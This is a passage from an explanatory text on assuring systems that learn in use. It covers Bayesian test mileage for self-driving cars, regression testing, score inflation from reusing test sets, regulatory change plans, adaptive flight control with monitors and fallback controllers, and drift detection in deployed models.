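Old evidence can also count through a prior belief. In Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor states only how likely it is that the car is already 100 times safer than a human driver. The calculation then makes the least favourable assumption consistent with that statement. If no deaths occur in the test, this means that the car either just meets the target or is very slightly worse than a human driver. After *n* miles without a death,

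odds of meeting the target = starting odds × *e*^(*dn*)

where *d* is the difference between the two death rates, about 1.08 per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence has odds of 9 to 1, and needs 19 to 1 for 95%. That takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million, which is more than the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

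After an update, the assessor has to decide how confident to be in the new version. The fleet of 100 cars needs about three more years of driving if 90% confidence is still reasonable, and about 22 if only 10% is. Miles driven by the old version can help justify the higher figure, but only with an argument that the new version resembles the old one in the ways that affect safety.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to forecast the effect of updates. They used 51 months of Waymo's records of how often human drivers took over from its self-driving cars. Their statistical models allow this rate to change as the software changes, and they used the errors in earlier forecasts to correct later ones. They recommend the method for planning tests, but not for measuring safety. Better software can make drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, so fewer takeovers need not mean fewer accidents.

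### Carrying old results over to a new version

Engineers use a *regression test*, which repeats earlier tests on a new version, to find out whether anything that worked has stopped working. It can also leave staff with far fewer answers to judge, because if both versions give the same answer to a case, and the right answer has not changed, the old verdict still applies. When the bank's new model agrees with the old one on 2,940 of 3,000 tested messages, staff have to judge only the other 60 answers. If nobody used the 3,000 messages to build the new model, they are still a random sample for testing it, and this counts as a full test.

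Developers can extend the method to inputs that nobody has judged before. The earlier limit added the whole disagreement rate to the old error, as if every difference were a new error. If people judge the differences, only those that the new version gets wrong have to count:

new error ≤ old error + probability that the versions differ and the new one is wrong

For example, an old version has passed 3,000 tests, so its error rate is at most 0.1%. The developers run both versions on 30,000 fresh inputs. The versions differ on 300 of them, and people judge the new one right every time. The share of inputs on which the versions differ and the new one is wrong is then at most 0.01%, so the new version's error rate is at most 0.11%. Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The developers needed 300 judgements instead of 3,000.

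This works only if the fresh inputs and the old tests both match current use and the right answers have stayed the same. After the bank moved lost cards to a new fraud team, two versions that both sent messages about lost cards to the card team would have agreed with each other and been wrong.

Replaying cases is harder when the system's actions affect what it sees next. Engineers can run a new version of a self-driving car's software on the camera images from an old journey. But if the new version brakes where the old one kept going, the remaining images no longer show what the car would have seen. From then on, the engineers need a simulator, and the test result depends on how realistic the simulator is.

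### Why reusing one test set inflates scores

A test set loses value when developers use it to improve the system, just as it does when a learning system memorises the testers' corrections. If a program fails 15 of 3,000 tests and the developers add a special rule for each of those cases, the next version will pass every test but still fail almost as often in use.

Scores can rise even if nobody looks at the questions. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate versions, all of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each on the same 1,000 questions. Chance typically moves a score by 1.3 points, so if the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will average about 82.4%. With a new candidate every day for a year, the highest score would average about 83.7%. The developer releases the version with the highest score and reports that score, but the version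 would still average 80% on new questions.

Retrained versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so selection alone usually inflates the score by less than this. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from writing special rules for them, but the developer can still pick the best version because that requires only the scores. A fresh test of the chosen version corrects the estimate, as long as the developer doesn't reject the result and try another version.

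Developers therefore need old test cases to check that particular faults have not returned, and fresh ones to estimate how often the new version fails.

### How regulators treat changes

A regulator could demand a new approval for every change, but then manufacturers might put off useful corrections. The alternatives are to exempt small changes or to approve some changes in advance.

Aviation mostly follows the first approach. The FAA's research report describes an industry guideline, ARP-4754A, which divides modifications into minor and major. Whoever proposes a modification should first analyse how it affects the original safety assessments, then confirm or revise that analysis after verification. A controller that changes its own gains in flight leaves no time for either step. The report, which does "not constitute FAA policy", suggests that existing standards could accommodate adaptive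 systems if engineers first did much more analysis of the whole system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve changes to them in advance. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers make a change without a new submission if it is "consistent with a predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already authorised. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks that a plan include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model that reads X-rays whenever hospitals adopt a new scanner, and to release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make.

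Under the plan, the manufacturer does not have to wait for a second approval, but it still has to test. The plan's value therefore depends on the tests in the protocol. If the manufacturer used the same X-rays to choose every new version, the scores would gradually come to overstate the system's performance, even though each change followed the plan.

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has a similar exemption for high-risk systems, which include many that assess creditworthiness. The provider must first carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes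 that the provider determined in advance and documented "shall not constitute a substantial modification" under Article 43(4).

It is debatable how much the provider has to determine in advance. On one reading, a bank could document only its update rule, which would not be enough to predict how the model will behave after a year. On another, it would have to document a limit, such as an error rate of no more than 3%, and how it will check that the model stays within it. The second reading seems better, because the exemption applies to "changes to the high-risk AI system and its performance", and a provider that cannot say how performance will change has not determined that change in advance.

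Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, meaning "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". This could apply to the bank whose high interest rates cause the defaults that its model predicts. It is less clear whether a frozen model that the bank retrains offline every month "continues to learn" in the Act's sense, although the feedback loop is the same.

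These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

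In aviation, the Act works through the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section contains the rule on feedback loops but not the exemption for changes determined in advance, so aviation companies cannot assume that EASA will offer the exemption. EASA based the rulemaking on its March 2024 guidance, which covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. It did not mention online learning when it announced the proposal, so it still seems to be starting from frozen models.

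### Aircraft that cannot wait for the next version

Freezing is a poor remedy when the system has to adapt faster than developers can release a new version, as after sudden damage to an aircraft. According to the FAA's report, adapting a controller's gains directly "may provide the only means to retain stability" after changes far beyond those the designers assumed. The report says this is hard to approve because there may be no safe set of gains to return to if the learning fails, so the case for safety may rest entirely on analysis done before the flight.

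Supporters of freezing can respond by pointing to gain scheduling, in which the flight computer chooses among sets of gains that engineers have already frozen and tested. Jacklin reports that engineers generally consider it good practice to use a non-adaptive controller if one performs acceptably.

The computer can also interpolate between sets. If the gain is 2 at 200 knots and 1.6 at 300 knots, it might use 1.8 at 250. Jacklin and colleagues warn that this may not work well in conditions nobody anticipated, or when the aircraft's response is highly nonlinear. Engineers would therefore also want to test some points in between.

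A schedule can include some kinds of damage. An aircraft might have four control surfaces, each of which could jam at any of 41 angles with any of 11 amounts of its area remaining. That makes 451 conditions per surface. If only one surface is damaged at a time, the engineers need about 1,800 extra sets of gains. Testing each set 3,000 times would take about 5.4 million simulated flights, which may be possible. If all four surfaces can be damaged at once, there are about 41 billion combinations.

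The computer also has to recognise the damage to choose the right set of gains. Aircraft measure their airspeed directly, but they may have no sensor that measures how much of an aileron is missing. If the computer misidentifies the damage, it will fly the aircraft with gains that engineers tested for a different kind of damage.

Gain scheduling therefore suits conditions that engineers can list and the aircraft can recognise. Jacklin and colleagues would reserve learning for cases where nobody can predict how the vehicle will respond, such as unexpected damage or a spacecraft that has to learn while docking. Even then, learning may not help, because an adaptive controller that takes too long to adjust can be less robust than a fixed one, according to the FAA's report.

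The Honeywell researchers chose a compromise for their own analysis. Their example controller calculates new parameters during flight but flies as a fixed controller until it receives a signal to use them, either from the pilot or from a system that monitors the aircraft's condition. The researchers suggest changing gradually from one kind of control to the other to avoid a jolt. They also suggest letting the controller learn before the signal arrives so that it has useful values ready, though values learned on an intact aircraft may be wrong for a damaged one.

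## Testing the learning process and monitoring it in use

Engineers have no time to freeze and re-test a controller that has to learn from damage in flight. But before release, they can test how it learns and prove limits on what it can learn. They can also monitor it in use, so that a simpler controller can take over if the learning goes wrong.

### Scenarios that teach and then test

To test a learner, somebody first has to teach it something. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, build each test, or scenario, from learning steps followed by evaluation steps. In a learning step, the program gives an answer and then receives the one its user would have preferred. In an evaluation step, it gives an answer and the tester measures how close this is to the expected one. The requirement has the form

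for every training sequence *D*: if *P*₁(*D*), then *P*₂(*M*(*D*))

where *M*(*D*) is the model that the program builds from *D*. For example, if a robot's training routes never use corridor C (*P*₁), then the robot should not use corridor C to get from A to B (*P*₂). The testers do not need to know what a correct model looks like inside. They only need to know how it should behave after that sequence.

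The researchers tried this on OCE, a prototype that combines nearby devices and programs into an application and learns which combinations its user prefers. In one scenario, a user prefers to book meeting rooms by voice but uses text when the voice component disappears. When the voice component returns, OCE should offer it again, and it did in about 90 of 100 runs. In the other runs it was exploring, because its settings made it try an alternative 10% of the time.

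Another scenario exposed a fault. The user pairs an ordinary keyboard with the room's speaker, but a phone's on-screen keyboard with the phone's speaker. After four learning steps the on-screen keyboard disappeared, so OCE should have chosen the room's speaker, but in about 90 of 100 runs it chose the phone's. The 10 or so correct choices were luck, again the result of exploration.

A single run of either scenario would therefore have given the wrong verdict about 10% of the time. Taking the majority verdict from five runs would reduce this to about 0.9%. But even 100 runs of one scenario test only one training sequence.

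The method would have caught the temperature alarm that stayed silent at 65 degrees, but only if a tester had thought to try a slow climb. The scenario would raise the readings from 50 to 65 degrees by half a degree per step and require the alarm to sound by the end. The alarm would fail this test on the first run. Demougeot and colleagues designed their scenarios by hand, which they acknowledge takes a lot of work and can easily lead to oversights.

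### Tests that develop with the system

Gabor and colleagues propose *scenario coevolution*, in which the tests change along with the system. Developers keep a growing collection of scenarios, each recording a situation, what the system did, whether it met its goal and how well. They also add useful things the system does that nobody asked for, so they will notice if it later loses the ability. Each new version of the collection has to be at least as demanding as the last.

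In one part of the process, a search program looks for situations that the system handles badly, the developers train the system on them, and the search program then has to find harder ones. For the temperature alarm, the search could vary how fast the temperature rises, and would soon find that the alarm stays silent at any rate up to 1 degree per step.

Once a system has trained on the hard cases, passing them is no longer evidence that it can handle new ones, because it may have memorised them, as it can memorise corrections. Gabor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the final system test as separate as possible from the evolving collection, with little overlap in data. They admit that independent data are usually scarce.

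They also propose allowing the system to change less as it gets closer to use. It could adapt freely during development, less during installation and least in operation, when a person would normally step in if drastic change were needed. This suits an office assistant better than an aircraft that has just lost half an aileron and needs its largest change within seconds.

A collection like this needs good records. *AutonomyLens* (2026) describes a recent one for drones and other autonomous systems. It stores each scenario as a structured file with a version history. In one scenario, a drone might have to track a person in a dense area in gusty wind, with trees blocking the view. A language model can suggest variations, but somebody has to review them before use.

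Developers can continue such testing after release. In *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field*, Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino (2023) distinguish tests on the copy that people are using, tests on a separate copy in the same environment, and tests in the laboratory with data from the field. They argue that the tests should adapt as the system and its surroundings change, but would use them to supplement testing before release, not replace it.

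Testing a separate copy is by far the safest choice for a system that learns. A tester who entered 65 degrees five times into the live temperature alarm would have taught it to ignore 65 degrees. The same test on a copy leaves the live alarm unchanged, and the tester can delete the copy afterwards.

### A limit on every value that learning can reach

A proof can cover more sequences than anyone could test. Such proofs usually use a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity *V* that measures how far the learner is from its final solution. Liu and colleagues define *V* as zero at the solution, positive everywhere else nearby, and never increasing from one step to the next. A learner with such a function is *stable*, meaning that if it starts near the solution, it stays near it. If *V* falls at every step until it reaches zero, the learner also approaches the solution.

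Suppose a damaged aircraft needs a gain of 2.6 and the controller starts with 2. Each update closes a fraction *K* of the distance to 2.6. If *V* is the square of that distance, then

new *V* = (1 − *K*)² × old *V*

*V* never increases as long as *K* is between 0 and 2. With a larger *K*, each update overshoots by more than the last.

| Update | Gain when *K* = 0.5 | *V* | Gain when *K* = 2.5 | *V* |
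|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.09 | 3.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.53 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 4.10 |

The proof also limits the gain. If *V* starts at 0.36 and never increases, the distance from 2.6 never exceeds 0.6, so the gain stays between 2 and 3.2. This holds after any number of updates, even if *K* changes between updates within its limits. If engineers can show that the aircraft is safe at every gain from 2 to 3.2, they have covered every value this learner can reach, whatever its history.

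The guarantee no longer holds if the right gain changes. If a second failure changes it to 3.4 after the controller has reached 2.6, the distance becomes 0.8 and the gain could go anywhere between 2.6 and 4.2. The engineers would need to have checked that range too. For a proof to be useful, engineers therefore have to state which changes in the aircraft it covers.

### Why stable learning can be wrong

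The solution in a stability proof is whatever the data lead the learner to, which may be wrong. For example, when the controller learns from sensor noise in smooth flight, its gain moves smoothly from the correct value of 2 to 0.02, while *V* falls from about 3.9 to zero.

Every step in that process satisfies the definition of stability. So does the bank's model, which settled on a default rate that its own interest rates had raised. A learner whose error curve has two valleys can be stable in the shallower one.

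A proof that the network's parameters settle does not by itself show that the aircraft flies steadily while they do so. To show that, the engineers need a function *V* that includes the aircraft's motion as well as the learner's error. They therefore need a model of an aircraft that may have just lost part of a wing.

### The monitors for NASA's F-15 controller

Researchers at West Virginia University built monitors for NASA's adaptive F-15 controller because they did not think anyone could analyse every possible failure in advance. Liu and colleagues describe one monitor that looks for unusual data and another that checks whether the network is learning successfully.

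The first uses support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere that contains a set of normal data points. A mathematical transformation lets the boundary bend to follow the data, and anything outside it counts as new. The method needs only examples of normal flight, so the engineers don't have to list the failures. They must still choose how far outside the boundary a point must be to count, and a looser boundary misses more failures.

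The researchers fitted the boundary to 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. Each point combined sensor readings, such as speed and altitude, with the errors the network was learning to correct. They then ran two simulated flights, each lasting about 10 seconds, or 200 frames. At frame 100, they locked the left stabilator at 3 degrees in one flight and removed half of the right aileron in the other.

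The novelty scores peaked after frame 100 in both flights. More points fell outside the boundary after the aileron loss, and they fell further outside it, as one would expect from the more serious damage.

The second monitor calculated four quantities resembling Lyapunov functions. They compared distances within the network with distances in the data to measure how well the network represented its input. All four were low before the failures and rose sharply at frame 100. They returned almost to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, after the stabilator locked, but took longer after the aileron loss.

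| Monitor | Locked stabilator | Half the aileron missing |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty detector | Scores rose after frame 100 | Scores rose further |
| Learning monitor | Spike at frame 100, near zero about 50 frames later | Spike at frame 100, slower return |

The first monitor detects that something has happened to the aircraft, and the second shows when the network has adapted to it. Until then, as Liu and colleagues point out, the network's output deserves little confidence. Afterwards an engineer still has to judge whether the correction is good enough, because a low value on the second monitor means that the network fits its data, not that the aircraft is safe.

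This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a simulator and from two large, sudden failures. It gives almost no information about false alarms. Even if none of the 200 frames before the failures had raised one, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5% per frame by the 3/*n* bound, which is 18 a minute at 20 frames per second. The true uncertainty is greater because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and so are not independent tests. A boundary fitted to 40 seconds of flight might also treat an ordinary climb as new.

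Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, made the novelty detector fast enough for use in flight. Doubling the number of data points multiplies the computation by about eight in the original method and about three in the new one. The thesis also adds a "validity index" for each of the network's outputs, which is low where the network has had little training data. After an aileron loss, a low index could warn that the network's output was a guess because the aircraft had not yet tried the manoeuvre.

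The researchers wanted to use such monitors as filters that keep bad data out of the network and unsafe gains out of the controller. This requires correctly identifying the cause of strange data, because the network should ignore data from a broken sensor but learn from data that reflects a broken wing.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

A monitor is of little use unless something can act on its alarm. In the *Simplex architecture*, a learning controller flies the aircraft as long as the monitor's safety checks pass, and otherwise a simple, verified controller takes over. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to Sha (2001) and notes its later use in flight control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers and updating software on systems already running.

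The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for that controller to recover. Suppose the simple controller can recover whenever the nose is within 10 degrees of its target. A faulty learner can move the nose by 20 degrees per second, and the monitor takes 0.15 seconds to detect the fault and switch. The nose can travel another 3 degrees in that time, so the monitor's threshold has to be 7 degrees. The monitor will sometimes interrupt a learner that would have recovered by itself between 7 and 10 degrees.

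A controller's *region of attraction* is the set of conditions from which it can recover. Engineers have to restrict a learner more when they can prove only a small region. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge the provable region for mobile robots by preparing several simple controllers and calculating, while the robot runs, which conditions each can recover from. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and also when the main controller was learned and had no proof of its own.

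The learner can take over again when the danger has passed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable first. Without such a condition, a faulty learner could regain control at 6.9 degrees and lose it at 7 several times a second.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design's purpose as limiting the learner's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions hold. The design does not verify the learner itself. If it limits the learner as intended, the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so developers can retrain the learner as often as they like without repeating the argument.

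*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, warns that a common way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this promise. Measuring the monitor's success only with the old learner is one way to lose the promise, because a new learner may make less familiar mistakes, as in the self-driving car example. The engineers need an argument that the monitor works whatever the learner proposes.

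A sensor fault can defeat even a good monitor by making an unsafe aircraft appear safe. Damage is a deeper problem because engineers usually prove the simple controller's region of attraction for an intact aircraft. After the loss of half an aileron, that region may be much smaller, and in the worst case no fixed controller can recover the aircraft. A fallback therefore gives less protection in the emergencies that made designers want learning than it does against bad learning on an intact aircraft.

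Rushby suggested that regulators could treat monitoring as part of certification, with some of the evidence gathered while the system runs. He would require an explicit argument connecting safety goals to evidence, instead of compliance with a standard. A regulator could then accept a learning system whose behaviour nobody can predict, provided the argument shows that the monitor will detect trouble and that a safe response will follow.

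### Flight tests of a controller that learns in the air

Engineers have also tested online learning on a real aircraft. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a learning controller flown on a Cessna Citation II, a small jet that Delft University of Technology operates with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The controller started without a model of the aircraft. It moved the controls for about 20 seconds to measure how the aircraft responded, then learned to follow commands to pitch or roll at a given rate.

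Before the flights, the researchers looked for the conditions in which the controller would perform worst. There is little theory about how much safety margin an adaptive controller has, so they used a search program to vary the simulated aircraft. It could, for example, shift the centre of gravity by a few centimetres or change the effect of the controls by up to 10%. They then adjusted the controller's settings to cope with the worst aircraft the program had found. This is a small working example of the contest that Gabor and colleagues propose.

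Of 36 trials in 2022 and 2023, 29 met the specification. Four of the seven that did not were among the first eight. In one of these, the controller learned the effect of the controls the wrong way round and gave inverted commands. Later trials went much better, and the controller behaved similarly when the researchers repeated a trial.

They then used the flaps and landing gear as a mild substitute for damage, since both change how an aircraft responds. In some trials they set the flaps and gear before switching the controller on, and in others they extended and retracted them while the controller was learning.

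| Change | Successful trials when set beforehand | Successful trials when moved during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Landing gear down | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Flaps at 15 degrees | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Flaps at 40 degrees | 2 of 2, with slight oscillation | 0 of 2 |

The controller could fly with the flaps at 40 degrees if it had learned with them at that setting, but it failed both times the flaps moved to 40 degrees and back during learning. It would have passed a separate test of each flap setting. Two trials are too few to identify the cause, but they are a good reason to test sequences of conditions as well as single ones.

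Konatala and colleagues consider their requirement for adapting to such changes met, based on a flight with 15-degree flaps. That seems generous given the failures at 40 degrees. They did not test how the controller handles turbulence or engine failure, and they had to skip a planned test that would have connected the flight hardware to a simulated aircraft. During the flights, a second computer displayed the controller's data so engineers could watch the learning as it happened.

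### How long an alarm takes

A sudden failure on an F-15 shows up in the next frame, but a rise in a model's error rate is much harder to see because most of the model's answers are still right and people check only a few of them.

Suppose the bank's model sorts 10,000 messages a day and staff check 50. Its error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and the alarm needs 1,000 checked messages to detect the change reliably. Collecting them takes

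1,000 / 50 = 20 days

The model makes 300 more errors per day than before, so by then it has made 6,000 extra errors. If staff checked 200 messages a day, they would need only five days, and the extra errors would fall to 1,500.

The bank could also set the alarm to sound sooner. In the following table, staff still check 50 messages a day, and the alarm sounds if a batch contains at least the stated number of errors.

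| Batch size | Days | Extra errors by then | Alarm sounds at | False alarm per batch | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1,200 | 8 errors | 5% | 79% |
| 500 | 10 | 3,000 | 18 errors | 1% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6,000 | 34 errors | 0.2% | 99% |

The bank would have four or five false alarms a year with batches of 200, but only about one every 20 years with batches of 1,000. These figures apply when the error rate rises just as a new batch begins. If it rises partway through, the batch includes days from before and after the rise, and the alarm may not sound until the next batch.

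If the model also updates itself every minute, it goes through 28,800 versions in 20 days, and almost every checked message comes from a different version. An alarm then shows that recent versions made too many errors on average, but the current version could be better or worse than that average. To find out, staff would have to save a copy of the current version and test it on a fresh sample.

The right answers can also arrive late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud, since a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until long after approving it. If the bank had to wait 30 days for each right answer, its alarm would go off after 50 days and the extra errors would reach 15,000. With a wait of 180 days, the extra errors would reach 60,000.

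### False alarms

Calculations like the one for the bank assume that the checked cases are independent and that nothing else is changing, but both assumptions may be false on real data. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports tests of drift detectors with thresholds chosen to give false alarms in 5% of runs. In one set of experiments, the detectors typically took 119 to 144 steps to flag a sudden, large fall in accuracy on one class of cases.

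On two real data streams, the same approach gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. The researchers had chosen the detectors' thresholds on shuffled data, and shuffling removes any pattern over time. In their original order, the data contained changes of their own, and neighbouring cases resembled each other. When the researchers chose thresholds on data in the original order, the false alarms disappeared, but the detectors missed almost all of the faults.

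Many of those false alarms were triggered by real changes in the inputs, but not the kind the detectors were supposed to find. An engineer still has to investigate each alarm, and may stop doing so after a dozen that lead nowhere.

Published false-alarm rates also depend on the time limit for detecting a change. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as a true detection if it comes within a set period after the change, and as a false alarm if it comes later. The bank's alarm, which came 20 days after the change, would be a true detection under a 30-day limit but a false alarm under a 15-day limit.

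A monitor that learns what is normal can reduce false alarms, but it can also miss gradual changes, just as the temperature alarm never went off when the temperature climbed slowly enough. A monitor with a fixed boundary will eventually raise false alarms, because harmless seasonal changes will take the data outside that boundary. Engineers can run both, so that the fixed monitor limits how far the adaptive one can drift.

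### Monitoring without the right answers

When the right answers are late or missing, monitors can still compare current inputs with earlier ones. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and Yang of American Express present a method based on statistical process control, a factory technique that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. They report that the method detects drift accurately without the right answers.

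Such methods cannot detect every kind of drift. They would miss the bank's transfer of lost cards to a fraud team, because it changed the right answers but not the messages.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation of a mental-health model in which the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. None of the monitors that worked without the correct answers gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate access to those answers raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but when the answers arrived a month late, it raised no alarm during the simulation. The simulation covered only about 34 days, so a longer one might have shown a late alarm.

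Input monitors can also react to changes that hardly matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly statistically significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice. This happens easily with large samples. If the share of mortgage messages rises from 10% to 11%, a comparison of two days with 10,000 messages each will probably detect it, even though the bank's error rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%.

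Estimating how a change affects the error rate is more useful. When mortgage messages rise to half the total, the bank can reweight its old test results to match the new proportions and get the 6% error rate without checking any new messages. This method is called *importance weighting*, and it works as long as each kind of message is as hard for the system as before.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how monitoring can fail, using data from a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening suddenly falls. Customers may have lost interest, which makes them more likely to leave, or a database fault may have recorded zeros for people who still listen every day. The data look similar in both cases, but the model's errors are different.

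The researchers simulated both and compared importance weighting with *optimal transport*, a method that matches new records to old ones and assumes the right answers have stayed the same. The figures are average errors in estimating the model's F1 score.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
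| The database recorded false zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption about the cause was true, and worse than making no correction when that assumption was false. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on old records with known answers. If a fault has deleted the ages of 60% of current customers, they delete the ages from 60% of the old records. They then weight those records to match the current customers and run the model on them. In the music-service experiments with missing data, this reduced the average error in the estimated F1 score from 0.10 with importance weighting alone to 0.07.

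They also followed the model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults, while the correct answers arrived 37 days late. The method was better on average than importance weighting, but it missed a sharp decline in week 8. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, and the researchers could not explain the increase. Old records cannot reproduce this kind of change, and without current answers the service's operators would have learned of it more than a month later.

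For a system that learns in use, engineers would have to run the old records through a copy of the current version and repeat this as the system changes. Leest and colleagues did not test such systems and caution that their results may not extend to models that developers continually retrain.

### Choosing a response

The size of a detected change is a poor guide to what engineers should repair. In week 6 of the music-service example, the database failed to find profiles for a large share of customers, but repairing this would have helped the model very little. The most useful repair would have been to the payment data, where the fault looked smaller. By week 12 the listening data were badly out of date, yet restoring them would have slightly lowered the model's F1 score.

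*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) compares automatic responses to drift: retraining the model, alerting a person or restoring an earlier version. Restoring an earlier version helps if a bad update caused the errors, but not if the bank has reorganised its teams, because the earlier version also sends reports of lost cards to the wrong team. Retraining helps with the reorganisation, but makes the problem worse if hostile users have corrupted the recent data.

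When the researchers supplied the right answers without delay, the results improved on some streams of data but became clearly worse on another. They conclude that the effect of delay depends on the data. A bank that wants to automate its response would therefore have to test the whole loop of monitoring, decision and retraining on sequences of its own data, including some in which the first alarm is false.
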